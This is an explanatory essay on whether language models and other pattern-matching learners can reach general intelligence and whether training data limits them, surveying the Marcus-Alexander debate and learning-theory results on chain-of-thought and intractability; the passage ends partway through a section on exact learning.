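# Can Pattern-Matching Learning Systems Reach General Intelligence, and Is Training Data the Bottleneck?

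## What the dispute is about

Large language models are the best-known pattern-matching learners. They are programs that produce text by repeatedly calculating which word is likely to come next. They learn grammar, facts and methods of reasoning from statistical regularities in an enormous body of text, instead of having them programmed by hand. Researchers disagree about whether such learners can reach general intelligence, meaning competence across most of the cognitive tasks that people do, including learning unfamiliar ones. They also disagree about what holds present systems back: their size, their design or the data they learn from. The dispute predates large language models. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn complained that neural networks treat learning "as basically a sort of statistical modeling". *The New Associationism* (Rothschild, 2026)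 quotes this passage because the supposed weakness has since proved so powerful.

A public exchange in June 2022 set out the modern version of the dispute. In *My Bet*, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, had described a cycle in which a company shows off a new model, a critic finds trivial tasks that it fails and concludes that those tasks need true intelligence, and a bigger model then does them. The critic was usually Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had put about 150 prompts to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. In one of them, a lawyer finds his suit trousers stained but owns a clean and stylish bathing suit, and GPT-3 continued the story by having him decide to wear the bathing suit to court. Alexander took six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, ran them on a newer version and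 counted four clear successes. Davis pointed out that this test was biased, because repeating only the prompts that the old version got wrong can reveal improvement but not backsliding. On the full set he found a more modest gain, and some answers that had been correct were now wrong.

In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus granted that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to answer any given question correctly. But he thought the newer models still lacked a world model, an internal representation of how a situation is structured and how it changes, which can be used for prediction and planning. They drew on more data about how people put words together, which in his view helps a pattern matcher without giving it comprehension. He offered to bet that he and Davis would need no more than a day with GPT-4, then unreleased, to find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning.

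Alexander declined because he too expected them to find many. But he disputed that such failures show these systems can never reach general intelligence. GPT-2 had about 1 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a network stores what it has learned. GPT-3 had about 100 billion, and the human brain has 100 trillion, by a guess that Alexander himself called irresponsible. So a system 100,000 times smaller than the brain could reason a little, and one 1,000 times smaller could reason noticeably better. This comparison doesn't show where improvement must stop, though it also doesn't show that improvement will continue. Alexander also proposed that the brain begins by predicting arbitrary patterns and adds layers of abstraction to predict them better, until some of the layers form something that looks like formal logic. He drew on the mistakes of five-year-olds and unschooled peasants,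 and on the short evolutionary distance between chimpanzees and humans, but was only about 50% confident in this account.

The two men therefore interpret the same wrong answer differently. If world-modelling is a distinct ability that prediction cannot supply, the bathing suit answer shows that the model lacks it, and enlarging the model will only make the lack harder to see. If world-modelling is an advanced form of pattern matching, the answer shows a crude world model that can improve. A list of errors cannot settle which interpretation is right. A list of corrected errors cannot settle it either, because developers keep their training data secret and, as Marcus noted, may have added the published examples to it.

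In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus replied that he had claimed to have evidence, not proof. He put the probability that the field needs a paradigm shift at 90%, and read Alexander's bets as implying 60%. He put the probability that symbol manipulation is needed at 80%, compared with Alexander's 34%. In symbol manipulation, a program applies explicit rules to discrete symbols, as in algebra. He thought there was a less than 20% chance that scaling alone would be enough for existing kinds of network. He also said he would be proved wrong if a GPT-10 that differed from GPT-3 only in size could watch whole films and answer subtle questions about the characters' motives. This test is now hard to apply because developers have since changed how they train models as well as making them larger.

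### How developers make a language model

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In the first and largest stage, pretraining, the developer has the network guess each next token from those before it. The text comes from essentially the whole internet, according to The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026). Each guess takes the form of a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came:

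penalty = −log p(next token | preceding tokens)

With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave it one hundredth. An algorithm called gradient descent then calculates which way to adjust each parameter to reduce the penalty, adjusts them all slightly and repeats the process on more text. A network learns to recognise cats in labelled photographs by the same procedure, as Rothschild points out, but text doesn't need separate labels because the right token is already in it.

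Pretraining yields a model that continues text. Developers then train it on human judgements of its answers and, increasingly, by reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (Transformer, 2026), a survey of the field's dissenters, likens this reinforcement learning to a gym. The model attempts programming tasks or mathematical proofs, an automatic check marks the answers, and training reinforces whatever led to correct ones. Much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use comes from this training, although most of what a model knows still comes from pretraining. Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, argued that developers demonstrate reasoning systems on mathematics and code because they can generate large amounts of verified data in those fields. He doubted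 that an approach dependent on such checking would work well in the open-ended real world.

Such systems write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. In 2022 users discovered that the instruction "Let's think step by step" raised GPT-3's scores on a couple of well-known problem-solving tests. Davis added it to a question about when a cow that died yesterday would be alive again, and received an orderly derivation with the answer "nine months." Writing out steps can improve an answer, but it doesn't guarantee that the reasoning in them is sound.

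The developer fixes a model's parameters, or weights, before release. A user's correction can influence the rest of a conversation because it becomes part of the text the model reads, but it doesn't change the weights.

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, published in February 2026, Alexander took up the separate question of what sort of process training produces in those weights. He wrote that many neuroscientists think the brain learns by predicting its next sensory input, yet a person doing sums has no sense of predicting anything. Similarly, next-token prediction describes how a model was trained, but not how it works. His example is a study by Anthropic researchers of how the company's model, Claude, predicts where a line of text will break. They found that Claude represents quantities such as its position in the line as points along a helix in a six-dimensional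 space, and compares them by rotating these curves, which is very different from consulting a table of word frequencies. The example shows that a simple training task need not produce a simple mechanism, but it doesn't address Marcus's doubt about whether the mechanisms that training finds are good enough.

The training distribution is the range of cases from which the training data comes, along with how often each case occurs. If a system is trained mostly on sums of two- or three-digit numbers, a sum of two forty-digit numbers would be very unlikely under that distribution, and solving it correctly would be out-of-distribution generalisation.

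A statistical shortcut is a pattern that gives right answers on familiar cases but is not the rule that makes those answers right. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives the example of a case history in which a bat farmer has a cough and then develops another symptom. A model can guess "fever" because "cough" and "fever" often occur together. The essay argues that to keep improving at such predictions, a network must at some point encode a theory of the disease, so there is no clear ceiling on what it can learn from prediction. But the shortcut and the theory give the same answer for this patient, and a high score on ordinary patients would not show which one a model had learned.

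Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer some explanations over others that fit the same data. For example, a convolutional network, an image-processing design, must treat every small patch of a picture in the same way, so what it learns about cats in the left half of its photographs also applies in the right half. A network without this constraint might have to learn the same thing separately for each half.

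### What counts as general intelligence

The most familiar standard for general intelligence is breadth of competence. In 2024, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind graded AI systems by how many tasks they could do and how well. They rated the leading language models of the time "Emerging AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and found that no released system had reached the next level, "Competent AGI".

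Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, contrasts two more theoretical definitions. François Chollet proposed in 2019 that intelligence lies in how efficiently a system acquires new skills from little experience, whatever stock of skills it already has, and he built a set of abstract puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, to test this. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had defined intelligence in 2007 as performance across all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones:

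Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π)

Here V is the expected total reward of a system π in an environment μ, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. The sum includes every computable environment, and each additional bit of K halves an environment's weight.

Driving shows how much competence and sample efficiency can differ. Sample efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. The person who wrote Transformer's survey needed 50 hours of supervised driving to qualify for a Florida licence. The system that steers Waymo's driverless cars has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions in simulation. The two may be comparably competent on the road, but the person is far more sample-efficient, even allowing for a whole childhood of seeing and moving before the first lesson.

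The same disagreement applies to language models. A model whose training data covered nearly everything people do could be generally intelligent by the standard of breadth, but if it still needed thousands of examples to learn a new task, Chollet would not call it generally intelligent. More data clearly helps with breadth, but it is much less clear that it helps with efficiency. Legg and Hutter's sum gives no special weight to human affairs, so a system trained on human writing might do poorly in most of the environments that count, as might a person. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, suggested to Transformer that people may be no better than machines at learning in general, only better at learning what matters in the human world.

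### Three claims and their supporters

The possibility claim is that some pattern-matching learner, given some body of data, could become generally intelligent. The scaling hypothesis is the stronger claim that present learning methods will do so with enough model size, data and computation. The data claim is that data limits these systems more than their design or size does. Its advocates usually mean data quality, which is how much a given amount of data teaches a given learner. Quality depends on how correct, varied and densely structured the data is, and on whether it shows intermediate steps. A person can consistently accept any one of these claims about present systems while doubting another, and most of the parties do.

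Several of the best-known critics of scaling accept the possibility claim, at least by implication. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, says that scaling language models will not produce human-level AI, but his alternative is also a network that learns from data. It predicts a compressed, abstract summary of what comes next instead of every word or pixel, and he wants to pair it with a system that acts and learns from the consequences. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls the years from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and says that an age of research has returned, "just with big computers". David Silver, who led reinforcement learning at DeepMind, has founded a company to build systems that learn from their own experience without imitating human data. Transformer, which collected these objections to the current approach, found little hard evidence that the approach will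 stop working any time soon.

Neurosymbolic researchers want to supplement pattern matching by combining neural networks with explicit symbolic reasoning. Yuan Cao, another former DeepMind scientist, compares a language model to a net whose mesh gets finer with more data and parameters but still has holes. He would add a graph of concepts that the system can revise after release to take in new ideas. His company's showpiece is a 3D-printed sheet patterned on a butterfly's wing to be strong, flexible and light. It is weak support for his approach, because the writer and editor at Transformer obtained a passable-looking equivalent from Claude Opus 4.8, and scientists have published on such structures for decades. Marcus belongs to this camp, though he allowed in his 2025 article that scaling may be part of the solution.

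Rothschild offers a narrower defense of statistical learning. Critics once claimed to have principled reasons why neural networks could never think in a structured way. He thinks that argument has nearly collapsed, because gradual error correction has produced systems that do something much more like reasoning than like conditioning. This removes an objection to the possibility claim but lends less support to the scaling hypothesis, because he credits particular architectures as well as the learning mechanism, and he leaves open how much inborn structure human learners need.

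James Betker, who had spent almost a year training generative models at OpenAI, stated the data claim bluntly in *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* (jbetker, 2023). He reported that nearly every model with enough parameters and training time converges to the same point when it learns from the same dataset. Image generators with quite different designs ended up producing the same pictures. He concluded that a model's behaviour is "determined by your dataset, nothing else". He published no measurements, and the proviso about parameters and training time matters because two designs that reach the same point may need very different amounts of data and computation to get there. Rothschild even holds that networks could not feasibly have learned to recognise images without convolutional structure. If Betker is right, different data makes a different model, but it does not follow that some obtainable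 dataset would make a generally intelligent one.

Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* had already suggested that developing high-quality datasets might bring breakthroughs ten times faster than better algorithms alone. Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* (2025) supports this idea by tying each of four advances to a new source of data: image recognition to a large set of labelled pictures, language models to the text of the web, chatbots to human ratings, and reasoning models to automatic checkers. On this account, the methods were decades old. But the same history supports another reading, since the web was full of text long before anyone could learn much from it. Rothschild argues that datasets and computing power would have counted for little if researchers had not found ways to turn writing, drawing and game-playing into prediction problems with a usable error signal.

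Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, argues that the obstacle to artificial general intelligence is a lack of theory, not of data or scale, though he accepts that it is possible in principle. On his account, a given architecture, with its vocabulary and maximum input length, can represent only a fixed family of functions. Training selects one member of that family, and longer computation at the time of use changes only how the system draws answers from it. He defines a general intelligence as one that creates and improves explanations without limit, which requires it to enlarge the family itself. A language model can't do this because, as with a pocket calculator, only its engineers can change what it is able to represent. The argument depends heavily on his definition. A fixed family can still be immense, and Thomas would have to show that the explanations people actually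 come up with lie outside it.

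## Proofs of what a text predictor can learn

Thomas objects that a given architecture can represent only a fixed family of functions. How serious this limit is depends on how large the family is and how much of it training can reach. Both are partly mathematical questions. Theorists study whether a network can represent a function, whether training can find the right parameters in a reasonable time, and how many examples that takes.

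Universal approximation theorems deal only with what a network can represent. They guarantee that a large enough network, with suitable parameters, can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. But they give no method for finding the parameters, and the network may have to be enormous. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, restate a result that a network with one hidden layer can need on the order of (1/ε)^d parameters to approximate a function of d inputs to within ε. For ten inputs and an ε of 0.1, that is ten billion. A deep network whose connections match the function's structure needs on the order of d/ε², or about a thousand, but the function must be a combination of small parts that each depend on only a few inputs. Danhofer and colleagues prove that every function a computer can work out efficiently (in a number of steps that grows no faster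 than some polynomial in the length of the input) has this form, so representation is not much of an obstacle for deep networks.

Training is a much bigger obstacle when the learner sees only inputs and answers. Goldreich and others proved in 1986 that if one-way functions exist, no algorithm can learn every circuit of modest size in polynomial time from pairs of inputs and outputs, however the algorithm represents what it learns. One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of cryptography relies on them. The 1986 result, like a later intractability theorem by van Rooij and colleagues about learning humanlike behaviour, concerns the worst case. Networks do learn many particular functions from inputs and answers alone.

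### Malach's theorem

Malach's *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (2023) showed that this barrier disappears if the training text includes the intermediate steps as well as the answer. He proved that for any function a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can compute efficiently, and for any distribution of inputs, there is a dataset from which even a linear next-token predictor learns to approximate the function.

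A linear predictor is one of the simplest language models. It scores each candidate token with a weighted sum over the tokens so far, then outputs the token with the highest score. It has no attention, which transformers (the network design behind today's language models) use to pick out the earlier tokens that matter for the next one.

The proof relies on threshold gates, which output 1 if a weighted sum of their inputs reaches some cutoff and 0 otherwise. A circuit of such gates can perform any efficient Turing machine computation, with only a polynomial increase in size. Malach orders the gates so that each depends only on the original input and earlier gates, and has the predictor write each gate's output as a token. Each token is then the result of applying a linear rule to the text so far, and linear rules are easy to learn.

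The smallest example is XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. Suppose a linear rule could compute it by giving 1 whenever the bits, weighted by v and w, add up to at least a cutoff c. The inputs 1, 0 and 0, 1 must both give 1, so v and w are each at least c. The input 0, 0 must give 0, so c is above zero. Then v + w is at least 2c, which is more than c, so the rule wrongly gives 1 for the input 1, 1. A linear rule does work if the predictor first writes down the AND of the two bits, which is 1 only when both are 1. XOR is then 1 exactly when the sum of the bits, minus twice their AND, is at least 1.

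The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones. A predictor can find the parity of 1, 0, 1, 1 by combining the bits one at a time:

| What the predictor computes | Linear rule | Token it writes |
|---|---|---|
| AND of the first two bits, 1 and 0 | 1 + 0 is below 2 | 0 |
| Their XOR | 1 + 0 − 2×0 is at least 1 | 1 |
| AND of that result and the third bit, 1 | 1 + 1 is at least 2 | 1 |
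| Their XOR | 1 + 1 − 2×1 is below 1 | 0 |
| AND of that result and the fourth bit, 1 | 0 + 1 is below 2 | 0 |
| Their XOR | 0 + 1 − 2×0 is at least 1 | 1 |

The last token is the answer, and it is right because the string contains three ones.

In the version of this problem that theorists study, the learner has to work out from examples which bits count towards the parity. If it sees only answers, a guess that is wrong about a single bit agrees with them on half of all random inputs, which is no better than chance. Gradient descent, which improves a guess in small steps, therefore gets almost no indication that it is close. Malach cites proofs that gradient descent and related methods need on the order of 2^n steps for n bits, or about a thousand trillion for 50 bits. When the intermediate tokens are visible, each is the correct answer to a small problem, and the learner can solve these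 problems separately.

Malach also bounds the number of examples needed. Suppose that m(ε, δ) examples are enough to learn a single step with an error rate of at most ε and a probability of at most δ that training fails. Then m(ε/T, δ/T) examples are enough for a chain of T steps. The error limit for each step is T times stricter, so that the errors across the chain add up to no more than ε. In a chain of 100 steps with a total error of 1%, each step may be wrong on 0.01% of inputs. For linear rules, the number of examples grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε, so the chain needs about 100 times as many examples as a single step would at 1% error.

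This guarantee still holds when the model runs on its own output. In training, the model predicts from correct preceding tokens, while in use it predicts from tokens it wrote itself. Until its first mistake, those tokens are the correct ones, so only the first mistake matters, and the bound already includes it.

### The price of writing out the steps

Someone has to supply the intermediate steps. Malach measures how many are needed by length complexity, the smallest number of tokens that a given kind of predictor must write to compute every function in a given set. The method in the table above takes six tokens for four bits and 198 for 100 bits. A linear predictor can handle 100 bits with only seven tokens by writing the number of ones in binary, with the largest digit first. For 1, 0, 1, 1 it writes 0, 1, 1, which is three in binary, and the final digit is the parity.

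A more powerful predictor can also shorten the chain, but each step then becomes harder to learn. Malach considers predictors that can take the parity of up to k bits at once, which reduces the chain to roughly n/k steps. Combining 100 bits in pairs takes 99 steps, and there are 4,950 possible pairs of input bits. Combining them in tens takes only 11 steps, but there are about 17 trillion possible groups of ten. The number of examples needed for each step also rises, roughly in proportion to k log n, but much more slowly than the computing time. Because a better learner and more detailed data can each partly make up for a lack of the other, it is harder to single out either as the bottleneck.

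Malach tested the theory with two very simple models. One was a linear model with about 162 million parameters, trained on TinyStories, a collection of synthetic short stories in simple words. GPT-4 graded its continuations of 50 opening sentences, which averaged 6.3 out of 10 for grammar and 5.2 for plot. A transformer with 1 million parameters scored 6.9 and 5.6, and one with 33 million scored 8.0 and 6.9. In one of the linear model's stories, a tired girl puts a blanket on the ground and starts to cry: "Then, she heard a noise. It was a nearby tree." Malach concludes that much of the power of language models comes from next-token training on good data rather than from a particular architecture. The result supports this, but the linear model scored slightly lower than the small transformer despite having 162 times as many parameters, so the transformer architecture greatly reduced the number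 of parameters needed.

His other model was a network with 775 million parameters and no attention, which he trained to multiply four-digit numbers using text that spelled out the whole procedure. For 1394 × 8618, the network splits both numbers into digits, writes out all 16 products of their digits with the right powers of ten, and adds them up to get 12,013,492. On 1,000 problems held back from training, it got 96.9% exactly right. GPT-4 got 5.3%, but it had no such training for the task. A fairer comparison is Goat, a transformer with 7 billion parameters that other researchers had trained on arithmetic with intermediate steps, which also scored 96.9%. Malach's network had more detailed steps to learn from than Goat did, as well as special tokens for pairs of digits to be multiplied. Its sample efficiency was also very poor, since it went through 100 million training sequences to learn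 one procedure for numbers of one length.

Malach also trained a transformer with 70 million parameters on the same steps. It got 72% of individual digits right, compared with 99.5% for the larger network. He thought a bigger transformer might do better with far more computation. The gap between the two networks fits Betker's condition about parameters and training time.

### One predictor for every step

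Malach's linear predictor learns a separate rule for each position in the chain, whereas a language model uses the same parameters to write every token. Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, consider the separate rules the main deficiency of his theory, because the data required then grows in proportion to the length of the chain. They instead analysed a single predictor applied at every step.

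Their bounds depend on the predictor's VC dimension, a standard measure of flexibility. It is the largest number of inputs for which predictors of that kind can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. Joshi and colleagues showed that the number of examples needed grows at most with the logarithm of the chain's length when the learner sees the steps, but can grow in proportion to the length when it sees only final answers. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, then proved that the number need not grow at all when the steps are visible. They also proved that almost any rate of growth between none and proportional can occur when the learner sees only final answers.

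*Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) achieves the best possible bound for two-token alphabets with a simple method. The method trains several predictors on random resamples of the data and chooses each token by majority vote. Different predictors may go wrong at different steps, but for most prompts the majority is right at every step. A longer chain requires a few more predictors but no more worked examples.

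Joshi and colleagues also devised a predictor that can learn any program from an amount of data that depends on the program's length, not its running time. Each token records one step of a Turing machine: its new internal state, the symbol it writes on its tape and the direction it moves. The machine's program is a table that gives the next step for each combination of state and symbol, so the learner can fill in the table by copying the steps in the demonstrations. By their formula, about 58,000 demonstrations are enough to learn a 20-state machine to 99% accuracy with 99% confidence, whether it runs for a thousand steps or a billion.

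A learner could in principle identify a good program from the final answers alone, with a similar number of examples, because the number of possible tables with 20 states is limited. But it would have to search through those tables. Seeing the steps makes this search unnecessary, and Joshi and colleagues argue that this is perhaps the biggest advantage of visible steps. For predictors that apply a linear rule repeatedly, they proved that no efficient algorithm can learn from answers alone, under an assumption that follows from the difficulty of breaking standard encryption. If the steps are visible, an ordinary method for solving systems of linear inequalities is enough.

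This universal predictor has a strong inductive bias. To find the symbol the machine is about to read, the predictor must look back to the last time the machine visited that place on the tape, and Joshi and colleagues built this look-up into it. The look-up closely resembles attention, and they take the resemblance as a reason why transformers suit general computation. Their result therefore depends partly on architecture as well as on data.

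These bounds assume that the demonstrations contain no mistakes, that some predictor of the chosen kind reproduces them exactly, and that the test problems come from the training distribution. Human writing doesn't meet the first two conditions, and unfamiliar problems don't meet the third. Altabaa and colleagues cite a proof that, for a broad family of training objectives, when no available predictor fits the data exactly, the error of next-token prediction relative to the best model must grow with length. The guarantees also allow a small rate of error, whereas exact learning allows none on any input.

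### What transformers can compute

A transformer that answers without writing out intermediate steps passes its input through a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place the problems such a model can solve within TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve with a fixed number of layers and a polynomial number of gates. The circuit can be wider for a longer input, but it can't perform more operations in sequence. Most theorists believe, though nobody has proved, that this limit rules out many problems in which each step depends on the result of the last.

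Writing out intermediate steps gets around the limit because each new token sends the growing text through the layers again. The gain depends on the number of steps. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the model can solve only problems that a computer can solve with a logarithmic amount of memory, which is not far beyond TC⁰. If the number of steps is proportional to the input's length, the model can recognise every regular language, meaning every pattern that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can check. With a polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, the yes-or-no problems that computers can solve efficiently. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) credits this result to Merrill and Sabharwal. With no limit on steps, transformers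 can simulate any Turing machine.

An experiment in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows the difference in practice. Transformers had to combine a series of rearrangements of five items, like following a ball under shuffled cups. In some runs, the researchers supplied intermediate steps, which were the partial results after each rearrangement. Without these steps, the transformers were right about 20% of the time in most settings, which is no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5.

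Intermediate steps can help a transformer learn a task even when it doesn't need them to represent the answer. Parity is in TC⁰, so some setting of a transformer's parameters could compute it in one pass, but that setting is hard to find by training. Altabaa and colleagues cite a proof that transformers learn parity efficiently when they train with intermediate steps. They also cite simple planning tasks on which ordinary next-token training fails to produce an accurate predictor, so a model may fail to learn a procedure it can represent.

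These results mean that Thomas's fixed family is very large. If a model is allowed many steps, the family includes everything an ordinary computer can calculate in that time. His limit on input length still applies, because a real model can reread only a limited amount of its own working, but every physical computer has limited memory too.

### Where the dataset would come from

Malach's theorem is the strongest formal version of the claim that data is the bottleneck, because even a linear predictor would be enough with the right text. Malach concludes that if some computer program could achieve artificial general intelligence, then in theory simple next-token predictors could also reach it "given the appropriate data". This supports the possibility claim for anyone who accepts that general intelligence is computable. It doesn't support the scaling hypothesis, because more of the existing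 kinds of text may never include the right text.

The theorem shows that a suitable dataset exists, but not that anyone has it or could write it. In the proof, the dataset comes from a predictor that already simulates the target program and records each step. This is easy to do for multiplication, because people know the procedure and a short program can write out as many examples as a developer wants. To do the same for general intelligence, a developer would need a program that was already generally intelligent. The records might also be impractically long, since their length grows with the program's running time.

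People can supply some of the steps without knowing the whole program, as they do when they explain their reasoning. But Hanneke and colleagues compare learning from answers to studying a great mathematician's polished proofs without seeing the false starts, test cases and abandoned approaches behind them. A lot of published writing leaves out this kind of work too. Even a full record of the mathematician's notes would omit any thinking she couldn't put into words, and the theorem requires every step that the predictor can't make by itself.

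Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards partly gets around this shortage, because the model produces its own steps. Altabaa and colleagues cite a proof that feedback on outcomes alone needs at most polynomially more data than feedback on every step. But the proof bounds the number of examples, not the computing time, and a model that almost never reaches a correct answer will seldom have a successful chain of steps to learn from.

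## Proofs and arguments that they must fall short

Malach's theorem guarantees that a suitable dataset exists for any efficient computation, but only if the text shows the intermediate steps. Other theorists have argued that a system learning from what people ordinarily say and do must fail to learn or stop short of general intelligence. People also learn from limited and imperfect experience, so one test of each argument is whether it would also rule out human intelligence.

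### Learning to behave like a person

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) makes the most sweeping claim, that nobody can feasibly create human-like or human-level cognition by machine learning. The paper accepts that cognition is a form of computation, and therefore that a program that behaves like a person could exist. But it claims to prove that no learning method, present or future, could find such a program in a realistic amount of time.

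They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under much better conditions than any real developer. Ingenia can draw examples at will from a distribution D, and each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors or irrelevant details. Each situation s is a string of n bits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that a person might show in situation s. Ingenia must find a program A, within some limit on its size, that satisfies

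Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that the program does something human in a random situation. The fraction on the right is the score it would get by choosing behaviours at random, and ε(n) is a small margin that must not shrink faster than some power of n. Suppose each situation has two possible responses, one of them human, and the margin is 1/n². For 100-bit situations, a program would then pass if it were right 50.01% of the time. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed on every attempt, as long as the probability of success is not negligible.

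To prove that even this is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues show that a fast method for Ingenia's task would also solve a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. In that problem, each sample pairs a string of bits with a single bit, and either a short, efficient program predicts the single bit perfectly or no short program predicts it appreciably better than a coin toss. Hirahara proved in 2022 that working out which case holds is NP-hard, so a fast solution would also give fast solutions to a huge range of problems that theorists believe have none.

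Suppose that Ingenia had a fast method. Someone could give it samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, with the strings as situations and the single bits as behaviours, and test the resulting program on fresh samples. After enough attempts, the method will produce a program that clearly beats chance if a perfect predictor exists, but it can't do so in the other case. The best score would therefore quickly show which case holds. Since this should be impossible, Ingenia's method can't exist.

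Van Rooij and colleagues infer that any system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind, and they call such systems "decoys". They extend this to single abilities such as language and reasoning. If a system seems very human-like, they think its testers have not been critical enough. This makes the conclusion hard to refute by experiment, so its credibility depends heavily on the proof. If the proof is right, it also counts against the claim that training data is the bottleneck, because Ingenia fails even with perfect data.

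Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replied that nothing in the proof is specific to people. One could replace human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and the same steps would show that learning to label the photographs is intractable, yet networks have learned to do it. The same steps would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones, which is easy.

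He traces the error to two different uses of D. In the description of Ingenia's task, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it can be any distribution from which a computer can sample efficiently. A method might work on human behaviour but fail on the samples in Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case there is no contradiction. The proof does show, much like Goldreich's 1986 result, that no method can learn every efficiently computable function from examples.

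A problem that is hard in general can have many easy cases. The satisfiability problem is to decide whether a list of variables can be assigned true or false so that a given set of conditions is met. It is NP-hard in general, but a fast algorithm solves it whenever each condition involves only two variables. Van Rooij and colleagues would need to show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases, and Guerzhoy points out that human behaviour is highly structured. For example, chess players make legal moves, and the scenes people respond to share the regularities of natural images.

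According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij considers it significant that the proof covers only distributions that a computer can sample efficiently. Guerzhoy replies that this restriction excludes too little, because it still allows distributions in which the "behaviour" is the output of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly recover it. A 2024 report of a talk by van Rooij in Neerlandistiek, a Dutch website on language and literature, stated the theorem with the condition that it holds "without additional assumptions on the class of models". This condition matters because developers make such assumptions whenever they choose an architecture.

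Someone might try to repair the proof by pointing out that people can work through a hash function with pen and paper, so some human behaviour really is that hard to predict. Guerzhoy replies that if the data includes their written working, the learning problem may become much easier, as Malach's theorem would suggest. If the data leaves out the working, or a secret key they used, the failure is not very interesting. A person who had never seen the key couldn't predict the encrypted message either.

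If the theorem did apply to human behaviour, it would also seem to rule out children learning to talk and act like the people around them, which they do partly from examples. The theorem places no restriction on the learning method, so it should cover whatever method a child's brain uses. The natural explanation is that children only need biases that suit human life, not the ability to learn every possible distribution. External tools would not help Ingenia, because the theorem already allows any method, and a proof checker has no formal standard of human behaviour to check against.

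*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism in the Language of the Theory of Computation* (Guerzhoy, 2026) poses a related dilemma for anyone who thinks no physical process could feasibly produce human-level language. The Earth produced people, so either problems that seem intractable are tractable or an exponentially unlikely event took place. This is less of a problem for van Rooij and colleagues, because their theorem is about learning from samples of behaviour, and evolution had no samples of human behaviour to copy. Guerzhoy doesn't claim that such learning is feasible. In his earlier reply, he accepted that nobody may ever find the right inductive biases, but added that nobody has proved this.

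### No free lunch

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems show why inductive bias matters so much. As *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) summarises them, all learning algorithms perform equally well if every possible problem is equally likely.

There are eight strings of three bits, so there are 256 possible rules for assigning 0 or 1 to each string. If a learner has seen the answers for seven of the strings, and all were 0, only two rules fit, and they disagree about the eighth string. If all 256 rules were equally likely at the start, a learner that follows the pattern and guesses 0 will be right half the time, and so will a learner that guesses 1.

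The no-free-lunch theorems apply to people too. People manage to learn because the problems they meet are not a random sample of all possible problems, and their biases suit those problems. Brcic and Yampolskiy note that the theorems no longer apply in this way once the problems have more structure. That is why a convolutional network can do well on photographs. The theorems therefore rule out a learner that is good at every conceivable problem, but general intelligence in the ordinary sense doesn't require that. They don't show whether a transformer's biases suit the tasks that people do.

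### Being right on every input

The guarantees for learning from visible steps allow a small rate of error. György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, argue that this is the wrong standard for deduction, where a single mistaken step can spoil the conclusion. The four researchers, all at Google DeepMind, think that developers should aim for exact learning, a standard that Dana Angluin introduced in 1988. They contrast two quantities that a developer might try to minimise:

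statistical learning: the average of loss(x) over inputs x from the training distribution

exact learning: the maximum of loss(x) over all valid inputs x

Here the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A learner with an average loss of one in a million does very well by the statistical standard, but fails by the exact standard as completely as one that is always wrong. Exact learning is equivalent to doing well on every possible distribution of inputs, so it is the most extreme form of out-of-distribution generalisation.

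Their main example compares two numbers. One rule outputs yes if the left number is at least as large as the right, and the other only if it is strictly larger. Both are linear rules of the kind Malach's predictor uses. A learner can compute the difference by multiplying each binary digit by its place value, then adding the results for the left number and subtracting those for the right. The first rule outputs yes if the difference is at least 0, and the second if it is at least 1.

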